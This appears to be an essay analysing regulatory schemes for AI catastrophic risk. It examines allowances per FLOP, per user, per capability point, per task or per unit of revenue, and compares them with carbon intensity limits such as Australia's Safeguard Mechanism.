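Today's thresholds give developers a reason to underreport their compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) describes how they could do it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop. But DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on the outputs of a more powerful model of its own, R1, and the figure left out the cost of training R1. A developer could also leave out versions it abandoned, or publish a half-finished model and count only the work it did afterwards.

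Casper and colleagues propose counting all the compute a developer uses on a project, including compute spent on abandoned versions and on training teacher models such as R1. They would exempt the compute used to train models that the developer downloaded free from others, but not models that it had recently published itself. They would also exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as testing a model for national security dangers, so that careful developers don't reach a threshold sooner. Developers would have to justify each exemption in an itemized report that auditors can check.

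An allowance per FLOP would instead give developers a reason to overreport their compute, and some of these safeguards would then backfire. Counting abandoned versions would reward a developer for abandoning more of them. A developer that used one teacher model to train five others might try to count the teacher's compute five times. The exemption for safety work would become a penalty, because compute used for safety testing would earn no allowances, unlike compute used for advertising.

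Casper and colleagues also mention that training often involves many multiplications by zero, which they want to count because the chips perform them. That makes sense for a threshold, but under a risk allowance per FLOP, each one would increase the total risk a developer is allowed. Developers would also have a reason to train on data generated by models, which takes a lot of compute to produce, instead of data written by people, which takes almost none.

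Outside checks would help less than they do with a threshold. A cloud company can confirm how many calculations a customer ran without learning what they were for. That protects trade secrets but prevents the company from telling useful calculations from pointless ones. The company also earns more when its customers run more calculations.

Combining the allowances with a threshold wouldn't solve this. A developer just below 10^26 FLOP might hesitate to exaggerate its compute, but the leading developers are already above that threshold and would lose nothing by exaggerating.

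### A separate benchmark for each kind of run

A supporter of the scheme could reply that each kind of run should have its own benchmark. If developers received no allowances for harmless inference and one allowance per 10^24 FLOP of training, the developer in the example would receive 1,000 allowances however many customers it served.

This would stop developers from diluting their risk with inference, but they could still dilute it with harmless training runs, such as those for weather-forecasting models. The developer with the better algorithm would be worse off than before, with only 250 allowances for the same model. To stop developers from using weather models this way, the regulator would have to group training runs by how dangerous they are.

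The limit would also need a definition of training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or person scores the attempts, and the developer uses the scores to train the model. Generating the attempts is inference, but its purpose is training. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. The EU's AI Act also includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data, and Casper and colleagues would count still more.

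It would also be hard to decide how much of a model's danger to attribute to each experiment that came before it. Epoch AI reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs or inference. Many experiments produce no model that anyone will use, but some lead to the algorithms behind the next dangerous model.

With four kinds of work and five levels of danger, the regulator would need 20 benchmarks. Each would require an estimate of a risk that nobody can yet measure reliably, and the regulator would have to revise it at least once a year.

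Separate benchmarks can also discourage developers from switching to safer kinds of AI training, much as China's benchmarks give coal plants little reason to switch to gas. If the regulator gave dangerous kinds of training a looser benchmark because their typical risk was higher, a developer that moved from a safe kind to a dangerous one would receive more allowances. A single benchmark for all training would avoid this, but would let developers dilute their risk again.

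### How fast would the benchmark have to fall?

Even a perfect benchmark would have to fall very quickly to keep total risk constant, because compute is growing fast. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, that the computing power of newly added AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

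The 2.5-fold estimate, published in October 2026, is for the chips sold each quarter, but the number of calculations that developers can run depends on all the chips in use. In November, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimated that raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold. Newer chips are better at running agents than one would expect from their FLOP figures.

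| Measure or scheme | Yearly growth | Yearly cut in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| New AI chips sold each quarter (flow) | 2.5-fold | 60% needed |
| Raw computing capacity (stock) | 2.6-fold | 62% needed |
| Capacity to run AI agents (stock) | 4.6-fold | 78% needed |
| Many Canadian industrial carbon limits | – | 2% actual |
| American limit on lead in petrol, 1982–1986 | – | about 45% actual, on average |

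The required cut is 62 percent if the regulator measures risk per FLOP and 78 percent if it measures risk per unit of work that agents do. The two figures are compatible because each unit of raw capacity could support about 77 percent more agent work than a year earlier. If risk grew in step with that work, developers would have to cut the risk of each task by 78 percent to cut their risk per FLOP by 62 percent.

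The stock of AI compute can keep growing after annual sales level off. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. Suppose it grew from 100 units to 300. If companies add 500 units in each of the next two years, the stock reaches 800 and then 1,300. In the second of those years, the benchmark must fall by 38 percent to keep total risk from rising, even though sales haven't grown. A regulator that based the benchmark on sales would leave it unchanged.

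The limits on carbon tighten far more slowly. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, according to Epoch AI. If its allowances had been proportional to its computing power and the benchmark had tightened by 2 percent a year, as in much of Canada, its allowances would have grown about 16-fold. The American lead limit came closest to the necessary speed, but only for a few years and in a shrinking market.

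A delay like the one in China's 2025 benchmarks for power stations would also lead an AI regulator to issue too many allowances. If the regulator based its benchmark on compute figures that were eight months old, and compute was growing 2.6-fold a year, it would issue 89 percent more allowances than it intended.

Developers might nevertheless find a 62 percent cut easy to meet. If a developer's compute grew 2.6-fold because it served more customers with harmless models, its risk per FLOP would fall by 62 percent without any work on safety. A developer that used its new compute for more dangerous models might be unable to meet the same benchmark.

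### Rules on shares of compute

Some proposals would regulate how companies divide their compute instead of measuring risk. *How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggests that leading companies might have to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research. That would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Because this limit compares one amount of compute with another, auditors could check it without estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

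Auditors would still have to tell one use of compute from another. A company might disguise R&D as customer service by paying an outside firm to generate training data with the company's models and send it back. It could also train new models on records of its customers' conversations. AI Futures Project would ban both and give auditors extensive access to the companies.

AI Futures Project thinks regulators would struggle to tell safety research from work on capabilities. It would make companies publish the results and most of the code from their safety research, whereas Casper and colleagues ask companies to justify the safety label. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might avoid using their best methods in safety research, because they would have to reveal them. The group therefore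 suggests starting with a 5 percent minimum for safety and raising it once the rules work well.

A limit on shares of compute still rewards growth. Under the suggested split, a company that wants one more FLOP for capabilities must use 14 more to serve customers and 5 more for safety research. It might cut its prices to attract the extra customers, much as fuel companies sold more of the cleaner fuel to meet a limit on their average. Unlike an allowance per FLOP, the rule doesn't reward a company for running pointless calculations, because these would count as neither serving customers nor safety research.

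Growth in total compute can also cancel out the reduction from a limit. Suppose a company cuts the share of compute it uses for capabilities from 50 percent to 5 percent. If its total compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the amount it uses for capabilities will return to its original level in about two years and five months. At OpenAI's recent fourfold growth, that would take about 20 months. AI Futures Project also assumes that the published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would. With that included, the company would return to its original level in about 20 months at 2.6-fold growth and 14 months at fourfold growth.

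AI Futures Project would therefore measure models' capabilities regularly and adjust the minimum shares. It acknowledges that fixed shares would slow progress mostly while models were still relatively weak, even though a slowdown would be most valuable once they were stronger. If auditors could estimate risk well enough, the group would prefer to limit each company's risk directly.

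## What would a limit on risk per user or per level of capability reward?

To avoid rewarding pointless calculations, a regulator could divide a model's risk by its number of users or by its capability. Risk per user suits some everyday harms but is not very informative about catastrophes. Capability is more closely connected to catastrophic risk, but most capability scales have no true zero, so dividing by them gives arbitrary results.

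### Why user numbers matter for everyday harms

In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the European Commission, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) define a model's reach as the number of people who interact with it directly. This includes people who type questions into a chatbot, but not those who only read an article it wrote. They are mainly concerned about bias. A chatbot that leans slightly towards one political party or gets facts about climate change wrong has little effect on any one person, but the effects add up when millions of people use it. This can happen even if the model is far from the most advanced.

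If a biased chatbot changes the vote of one user in 10,000, it changes 100 votes when it has a million users and 100,000 when it has a billion. The harm may even grow faster than the number of users. Ten chatbots with 100 million users each might be biased in different directions and partly cancel out, whereas one chatbot with a billion users pushes everyone the same way.

The EU's AI Act lists user numbers among its criteria for systemic risk. A model below the law's compute threshold can still face the stricter duties if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria include the number of registered end users and a high impact on the EU market, which the law presumes once a company has made the model available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. *Recital 111* describes the decision as an overall assessment, so user numbers alone need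 not settle it. More users make stricter duties more likely under the Act, whereas an allowance per user would permit a company more risk as it gained users.

### A small rate among a billion people

OpenAI has published rates for one kind of everyday problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what share of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of a mental-health crisis or of unusual attachment to the chatbot. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplied these shares by about 800 million weekly users. By September 2026 OpenAI was reporting 1.2 billion weekly users, and the same shares would then give much larger counts:

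| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People at 800 million users | People at 1.2 billion users | Share that would keep the count level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 | 0.047% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 0.10% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 0.10% |

When the number of users grows by half, each rate has to fall by a third to keep the count level.

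These figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since any group of 800 million people includes many in crisis. A limit on the share of users in crisis could also lead a company to close their accounts, much as schools raised their pass rates by excusing weak pupils from the exam. A limit on how often the chatbot responds badly would be better. OpenAI estimates that an update in 2025 cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 percent in conversations about psychosis, mania or suicide. If the number of such conversations then grew by 50 percent, the total number of bad responses would still fall by almost half, because safety improved faster than use grew. Further growth could raise the total again unless the company made further improvements.

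Whether the limit is set per user or per message also matters. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users and 0.01 percent of messages. If users without these signs sent twice as many messages, the rate per message would fall by almost half, but just as many people would be in crisis. A limit per message would therefore reward a company for keeping people talking, even though excessive attachment to the chatbot is one of the problems the limit should prevent.

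OpenAI warns that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the numbers considerably. Suppose 700 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the company's software detects 630 of them but wrongly flags 1,000 other people. The reported rate is then 0.16 percent. Halving the number of false alarms would lower that rate by 31 percent without making any user safer. That is nearly the cut needed to keep the total from rising when the number of users grows by 50 percent.

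### A few dangerous users

Röttger and colleagues write that "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes". They say the harms of very capable models depend more on deliberate misuse than the harms of ordinary use do.

Suppose again that one allowance permits a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe in a year. A developer has a billion users and imposes a one-in-a-thousand risk. The regulator grants one allowance per million users, so the developer has exactly the 1,000 it needs. Most of the risk comes from a few dozen people who want to build a weapon and signed up as soon as the model could help them. The next 500 million users, who want help with recipes and homework, add almost nothing to the risk but bring the developer 500 more allowances, which it can sell or use for a more dangerous model.

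For common crimes such as fraud, the number of criminals using a model may well grow with its total number of users. This is less likely for attacks that few people have the skill or desire to attempt, because those people will look for a useful model even if it isn't popular.

An allowance per user could also discourage safeguards. Suppose an identity check would cut the developer's risk by 4 percent, saving 40 allowances, but 5 percent of users would leave to avoid it. The developer would lose 50 allowances, for a net loss of 10, before counting any lost revenue. With a fixed number of allowances, it would be 40 better off.

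### Models without customers

A model that a company uses only in its own laboratory may have no outside users. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examines how much AI is speeding up AI research inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's main finding as being that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI is doing some of the research. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The possible danger from this research doesn't depend on how many customers Anthropic has.

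If the regulator counted the risk from internal models, a company could cover it with allowances from an unrelated product. A company with a billion users of a nearly harmless chatbot could use the chatbot's allowances to cover an internal model with a one-in-a-thousand risk. A laboratory with the same internal model and no products would have to buy 1,000 allowances.

If the regulator counted only released models, companies would have a reason to keep their most dangerous ones in-house. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model, which Springlex's *Annex XIII* reprints, leaves out models that companies use for research and development before placing them on the market.

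### Free accounts

Users are also cheap to add. At $1 million per allowance, each user would be worth $1 a year to the developer. Röttger and colleagues suggest counting people who send more than a certain number of requests in a period such as a month, and setting that number low enough to include casual users. At the computing costs and query size given in the previous section, one query costs about $0.0006, so an account that sends five queries a month costs about 3 cents a year in computing.

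A developer could create accounts, have software send the queries, and earn about 30 times what it spent. This would remain profitable until the allowance price fell to about $34,000. Under an allowance per FLOP, running pointless calculations would stop being profitable at $1.4 million. At a price of $34,000, developers would act as if a catastrophe cost only $34 billion.

Identity checks would stop most of this, and would limit a company's users to the number of people in the world. A company with 1.2 billion users could increase that number only about sevenfold, whereas compute has no such ceiling. But a company can still attract real people cheaply, for example by adding a chatbot to a messaging app they already use.

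Double counting would also become a bigger problem. Röttger and colleagues expect some, for instance when people use the same model through two providers, but consider the effect negligible. That is reasonable for a threshold in the millions, which gives companies no reason to exaggerate. With an allowance per user, every company would get an allowance for each person who tried its chatbot, including people already counted by other companies. If everyone used three chatbots instead of one, the permitted risk would triple even if no new people used AI.

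### The case for dividing by capability

A limit per level of capability would reward developers for finding safer ways to reach the same capability. Suppose two developers build equally capable models. One uses all the training data it can find and needs 1,000 allowances to cover its model's risk. The other leaves out detailed information about dangerous viruses and needs only 400. If the regulator gives each developer 700 allowances, the first must buy 300 and the second can sell 300.

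Neither developer could earn more allowances by running idle chips or opening empty accounts. A developer would also no longer lose allowances by inventing a more efficient algorithm, because it would receive the same number for training the same model with less compute.

This approach also seems to compare danger with usefulness. Customers want a capable model as builders want steel, whereas nobody wants a calculation for its own sake. But a high test score doesn't guarantee that a model is useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard it expects of its employees.

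### How Epoch AI scores capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. They assume that

expected test score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent. Each model has a capability, and each test has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent. If its capability is one unit higher and the slope is 2, it should score 88 percent. Ho and colleagues chose the values that best fit 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests. This makes it possible to compare an old model with a new one even if they never took the same test.

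The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would not change the predicted scores. Halving all these values and doubling the slopes would not change the scores either. The researchers therefore had to choose a zero, and picked the difficulty of an older test called WinoGrande.

For the public index, Epoch AI shifted and stretched the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It describes the scale as arbitrary and absolute values as meaningless on their own. Two scores can be meaningfully compared by their difference but not by their ratio. The same is true of temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius doubles the number, but the same change in Fahrenheit is from 50 to 68.

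### Two models on two scales

Suppose Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed 100 allowances and GPT-5 needed 130. These risks are invented, but the capability scores are real:

| Scale | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score | GPT-5's score | Claude's allowances needed per point | GPT-5's allowances needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' original units | 1.81 | 2.65 | 55 | 49 |
| Epoch AI's public index | 130 | 150 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

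In the original units, GPT-5 has the lower risk intensity. On the public index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet does. Nothing about either model has changed. (The original score for Claude is for its June 2024 version and the one for GPT-5 is for its high setting. The October 2024 version of Claude scored 1.97, which would lead to the same reversal.)

A regulator could therefore favour either company by moving the zero point of the capability scale. If zero were far below both scores, the companies would receive almost the same number of allowances, and the limit would work like a limit per model. If zero were set at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, that model's developer would receive no allowances.

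The public index also reduces many abilities to one number. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better than predicted on a programming test and worse than predicted on a test that involves images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* proposes four measures of skill, partly because some tests are trivial for people but hard for AI. With a single number, a developer could earn extra allowances by making its model better at understanding images, then use them to cover a greater ability to break into computers. A regulator that used four measures would have to decide how many allowances each kind of skill should earn.

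### A measure with a real zero

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures capability by how long tasks take people. METR hires skilled professionals to do over a hundred tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records their times. It then runs an AI model on each task several times and fits a curve to its success rate. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, which is the time people need for such tasks, not the time the model runs.

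A time horizon has a real zero, so a two-hour horizon is twice as long as a one-hour horizon whether METR records it in minutes or days. But a model with twice the horizon need not be twice as useful or twice as dangerous. Ho and colleagues found that they could predict time horizons fairly well from their own scores:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

This gives about 8 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 181 minutes for GPT-5. With the invented risks above, GPT-5 would have about one-seventeenth of the risk per minute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though it is the more dangerous model.

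The result also depends on which tasks METR chooses. Its later work found similar growth in other fields but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in one important range of lengths. Getting one or two more of them right would noticeably raise a model's horizon, and a developer could do this by training on similar tasks.

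In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The measure would therefore be least reliable for the models that most worried a regulator.

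### An index that keeps changing

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes another widely used index, a weighted average of nine sets of tests on office work, programming, science and general knowledge. A score of zero on this index is not a real zero, because a model could fail every test and still have many abilities that the tests are too hard to detect.

One of the nine parts is an Elo rating, a type of score from chess based on who beats whom. Like Epoch AI's index, it has an arbitrary zero. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides the result by 2,000. Ratings of 1,000 and 1,500 then become 0.25 and 0.5, so the second looks twice as high as the first. Without the subtraction, it would be only one and a half times as high.

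The company also replaces tests that have become too easy, which shifts the zero point of the scale. The best models scored about 50 on version 4.0, introduced in January 2026, compared with 73 on the previous version, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. The company used nine versions of the index between January and November.

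These changes don't affect all models equally. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) lists scores from 7 June, shortly before one revision, and Artificial Analysis (2026) gives the new ones:

| Model | Before the revision | After | Change in allowances at a fixed benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | −9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 | −15% |

DeepSeek would have lost a larger share of its allowances than Anthropic without changing its model. Another update in August raised scores slightly through better grading alone (Artificial Analysis, 2026). These revisions help customers choose a model because newer tests separate the best models more clearly. But if allowances worth billions of dollars depended on the index, companies would dispute every change.

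### Paying developers to advance

An allowance per point of capability would give the most permitted risk to the developer that advances furthest. How much more it would receive depends on the scale. Up to late 2025, the best models' capability rose by about 0.55 of Ho and colleagues' units a year. Starting from GPT-5, the same year of progress looks very different on each scale:

| Scale | Score at the start | Score a year later | Cut in the benchmark needed to keep permitted risk per model constant |
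|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's public index | 150 | about 163 | 8% |
| Original units | 2.65 | 3.20 | 17% |
| METR's time horizon, as predicted by the formula | 3 hours | 23 hours | 87% |

Suppose a developer has 1,000 allowances and raises its model from 150 to 160 on the public index. If the regulator grants allowances per point, the developer receives 67 more, worth $67 million at $1 million each, which would roughly pay for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. According to Epoch AI, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon when the index was launched, so the same 10-point gain would quadruple the time horizon. If the regulator instead grants allowances per hour of time horizon, the developer receives 3,000 more, worth $3 billion.

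Now suppose that the risk also doubles with every 5 points, so that the new model needs 4,000 allowances. With a fixed benchmark on the public index, the developer has only 1,067. It must cut the model's risk by 73 percent or buy the other 2,933 allowances. The rule would be strict if risk rose much faster than the index, as long as the regulator could measure the risk and kept the benchmark fixed. If the regulator instead reset the benchmark to match what the industry needed, as China did for power stations, the benchmark would rise from 6.7 to 25 allowances per point. If allowances were given per hour of time horizon, the permitted risk would quadruple even with a fixed benchmark.

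*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) concludes that a recent moderate increase in Epoch AI's index produced a large increase in the amount of AI research that models could do. A regulator that estimated risk from past index scores could easily miss such a jump. The developer would then receive more allowances for its higher score, but be required to hold fewer than its actual risk warrants.

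Capability scores also can't be added together the way tonnes of steel can. Two models that each score 150 are not equivalent to one that scores 300. If the regulator gave allowances for every model, a developer could release ten slightly different versions and collect ten times as many. If it counted only each developer's best model, a company could split into ten developers. A limit on total points wouldn't help, because one very capable model could be far more dangerous than many weaker ones with the same total.

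A regulator could keep the main advantage of this approach without dividing by capability. It could compare models with similar capability scores and require each new model to be no riskier than the safest existing one at that level. This rule would work wherever the zero of the capability scale was set, because it would depend only on which models have similar scores. The rule would not determine how much risk to allow at a level that no model had reached before.

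### Tasks and revenue

The number of tasks a model completes is closer to what customers pay for, but companies could easily inflate it. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a single thousand-hour task, because someone could split them up. A company that received allowances per task would want to split its work as finely as possible. The regulator could weight each task by how long a person would need to do it, but it would have to estimate that time for billions of tasks.

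Revenue is easier to audit, but it depends on prices. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis calculated that an average task in its index cost $1.78 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $0.04 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If developers received allowances per dollar of revenue, Anthropic would get about 44 times as many as DeepSeek for the same task, although Opus scored only about a quarter higher. A developer that cut its prices would also lose allowances unless its sales volume grew enough to compensate.

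Here is how the five denominators do on the four tests from the reactor and airline examples:

| Denominator | Tracks catastrophic risk? | Hard to inflate? | What allowances would subsidize | Yearly cut in the benchmark needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Loosely | No, unless allowances are cheap | Any calculation, including harmless ones | About 62% |
| Users | Poorly | Only with identity checks | Free accounts and popular apps | About 33% at ChatGPT's recent growth |
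| Capability | More closely, but a general score can miss specific dangers | Partly, because developers can train for the tests | Faster progress and more versions of each model | 8% to 87%, depending on the scale |
| Tasks | Loosely | No, because companies can split them | Many small requests | 78% if tasks grow as fast as the capacity to run agents |
| Revenue | Poorly | Partly, because companies can raise prices | Expensive services | Depends on prices as well as use |

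## What would hold the total within a limit?

A limit per unit of output fixes the rate but doesn't limit the total. To limit the total, a government has to choose it first and then divide it among firms. The government can still base each firm's share on output, but firms then compete for shares by producing more.

### A benchmark that shrinks as output grows

Under an absolute cap, the regulator can recalculate the benchmark every year:

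benchmark = total budget ÷ total activity

If output doubles, the benchmark halves. When a cap covers several products with different benchmarks, the regulator can multiply all of them by one scaling factor:

scaling factor = total budget ÷ sum of (output × benchmark)

Suppose the cap is 100 allowances, and the benchmarks entitle steelmakers to 60 and cement companies to 40. If steel output grows by half, the claims add up to 130 and the scaling factor is 0.77. Steelmakers then receive 69 allowances and cement companies 31. The cement companies lose 23 percent of their allowances even though their output hasn't changed.

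This makes planning harder, because no company knows its allocation until all the others have reported their output. The regulator can avoid the wait by dividing the budget according to last year's output. The shares still add up to 100 percent, so the total doesn't change.

### Australia's legal limit on the total

Australia combines a limit per unit with a legal limit on the total. Its Safeguard Mechanism applies to about 200 mines, gas plants, factories and other sites that each emit more than 100,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year. Each site's limit, called its baseline, is its production multiplied by the emissions permitted per unit of output. A site that emits less than its baseline earns credits, and one that emits more must hand in credits or offsets bought from projects such as forest regrowth.

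A 2023 reform kept the baselines that grow with production and abolished the fixed ones, as the Department of Climate Change, Energy, the Environment and Water's *Safeguard Mechanism Reforms* (2023) explains. But the law now also limits net emissions (emissions minus the credits and offsets that companies hand in) to 1,233 million tonnes over the decade to June 2030, and to 100 million tonnes in the last year of that decade.

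Most sites' permitted emissions per unit of output fall by 4.9 percent of their starting level each year, a rate that includes a reserve for unexpected growth. New sites must match international best practice. If emissions are still likely to exceed the legal limits, the climate minister must act, for example by changing the rules after a consultation. The tonnes that sites may emit still rise with production, so keeping the total within the limits depends on the minister tightening the rules in time.

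After 2030, the rules provisionally cut the permitted intensity by 3.285 percent a year, according to ERM's *Beyond compliance*. Seven cuts of 4.9 percent and twenty of 3.285 percent add up to exactly 100 percent, so the limit would reach zero in 2049–50. A limit of zero per unit is also a limit of zero in total, and it doesn't subsidize output. Up to 2030, a site's baseline rises whenever its production grows by more than about 5 to 7 percent a year. After that, each cut is a growing share of the remaining intensity, so the growth needed to raise a baseline climbs from about 5 percent a year to 10 percent around 2040 and 100 percent just before the limit reaches zero.

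The Clean Energy Regulator's *2024–25 Safeguard Mechanism data insights* gives the results so far:

| Million tonnes | Sum of all baselines | Emissions | Net emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 179.8 | 137.1 | 136.9 |
| 2021–22 | 175.6 | 137.5 | 137.4 |
| 2022–23 | 171.6 | 138.6 | 137.8 |
| 2023–24 (first year of the reform) | 136.1 | 136.0 | 127.3 |
| 2024–25 | 126.2 | 132.8 | 120.3 |

Before the reform, the baselines totalled 24 to 31 percent more than the sites emitted, so they can't have constrained many companies. In 2024–25, emissions exceeded the sum of the baselines for the first time.

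Net emissions fell by 17.5 million tonnes in two years, but the sites' own emissions fell by only 5.8 million. The other two-thirds came from offsets and credits. Offsets have cost only 30 to 40 Australian dollars each since 2023, according to the Carbon Market Institute's *SGM Review Priorities* (2026). Oil and gas sites made the largest cut in emissions in 2024–25, and the Clean Energy Regulator attributes about half of that cut to lower output. The number of covered sites also fell, from 219 to 208, and a site that drops just below the threshold is no longer counted in the total, although it still emits.

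Companies used 659.6 million tonnes of the budget in the first half of the decade, which leaves about 115 million a year for the second half. If net emissions stayed at their 2024–25 level, the decade's total would exceed the budget by 28 million tonnes. If they fell in a straight line to 100 million by 2029–30, the total would be about 33 million below it.

The regulator's formula understates net emissions. Suppose two sites each have a baseline of 100 tonnes. One emits 90 and earns 10 credits, and the other emits 110 and hands in those credits. Together they emit 200 tonnes, but the formula counts 90 for the first site and 100 for the second, a total of 190. Companies have handed in only about 4 million credits since the reform, so the error is still small. But they have received 15 million, and handing in the rest would lower recorded emissions by 11 million tonnes without lowering actual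 emissions.

Critics also object to who earns the credits. The Point's *How the Safeguard Mechanism rewards fossil fuel companies for polluting more* (2026) reports that a third of the credits for 2024–25 went to fossil fuel projects whose emissions had risen. This can happen under any limit per unit, when a site that emits less per unit than its limit allows expands. The complaint is stronger for Prelude, Shell's floating gas plant, because officials based its permitted intensity on a period when safety incidents had made production unusually inefficient, so normal operation now earns credits. Prelude received about three-quarters of the $136 million in credits that went to 11 fossil fuel companies with rising emissions over two years.

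The government is now reviewing the scheme and must set the rates for 2030 to 2035 by July 2027. RepuTex's *Safeguard Mechanism emissions and baseline sensitivities* (2026) models uncertainties for the review, including higher fossil fuel production and the treatment of expanding sites. The Productivity Commission's *Safeguard Mechanism review* (2026), a submission by the government's economic advisers, supports covering more sites, putting a carbon charge on imported cement and clinker, and removing the overlapping help for companies that compete with imports.

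Requiring a minister to step in works best when activity grows slowly. AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. If it kept growing at that rate and the risk per unit stayed the same, total risk would rise by 61 percent during a six-month consultation.

### Taking away the reward for producing more

A government can also remove the output subsidy itself, for example by giving each firm a fixed number of allowances based on a past period, so that producing more earns it no extra allowances. That base period must never change, because updating it brings back the subsidy with a delay. Suppose a regulator resets allocations every five years, giving each plant 0.8 allowances a year for each tonne of its average annual output over the previous five years. One extra tonne this year raises that average by 0.2 tonnes and brings the plant 0.16 allowances in each year of the next five-year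 period, or 0.8 in total. The plant gets as many allowances as under output-based allocation, but about five years later on average. At $100 per allowance and 5 percent interest, the subsidy is worth about $63 today instead of $80.

Fixed allocations have other drawbacks, which Branger and Sato (2017) discuss in *Solving the clinker dilemma with hybrid output-based allocation*. A firm can move production abroad and sell its allowances. In a recession, firms receive far more allowances than they need, as happened in the European Union. Regulators then add rules for closures and new plants, which can create new distortions. For example, thresholds led cement companies to make extra clinker. Branger and Sato also cite evidence that European companies respond less to the value of allowances they could sell than to the cost of allowances they must buy.

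Auctioning avoids these windfalls and treats new and old firms alike, but it gives industry no protection from foreign competitors. A government can compromise by auctioning some allowances and giving out the rest in proportion to output. Branger and Sato cite a model in which the best output-based rate for European cement was about a third of the actual rate. A gradual shift to auctions cut costs in Goulder and colleagues' simulation of China's market.

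A part-auction holds the total only if the auctioned and output-based allowances come from the same budget. In the scheme that Meunier and colleagues analyse, they don't:

total emissions = allowances auctioned + output-based rate × output

If the government auctions 40 allowances and adds 0.2 per unit of output, growth in output from 150 to 200 units raises the total from 70 to 80 allowances. Meunier and colleagues intend this increase, so that firms get more allowances in a boom.

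The last option is to keep the output subsidy and charge buyers the same amount. In the one-product example, a standard of 0.6 tonnes per unit gives firms $24 in allowances per unit and leads to a price of $58. A consumption charge of $24 raises what buyers pay to $82, the same as under the $40 tax, and they buy 118 units instead of 142. The charge applies to imports too, so an imported product that sells for $70 would cost buyers $94. Domestic firms keep their customers, and buyers pay for the remaining emissions. But the government has to change the charge whenever the allowance price or benchmark changes. To treat imports equally, it also has to collect the charge on every product that contains steel or cement.

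A consumption charge doesn't fix the total either. The table shows what happens under each rule when buyers come to want 40 more units at every price:

| Rule | Allowance price, before and after | Units sold, before and after | Emissions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of 0.6 | $40, $40 | 142, 182 | 85.2, 109.2 |
| Standard of 0.6 with a $24 consumption charge | $40, $40 | 118, 158 | 70.8, 94.8 |
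| Cap, all allowances by output | $49, $59 | 138, 173 | 70.8, 70.8 |
| Cap, half by output and half auctioned | $45, $56 | 128, 162 | 70.8, 70.8 |
| Cap, all fixed or auctioned | $40, $53 | 118, 151 | 70.8, 70.8 |

Only the caps keep the total within a limit. In Fischer's capped case, before demand grows, auctioning only half the allowances removes most of the loss, reducing it from $255 to about $60.

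### Three AI developers and one budget

No AI regulator has tried any of these remedies. The following example applies them to AI with invented risk figures.

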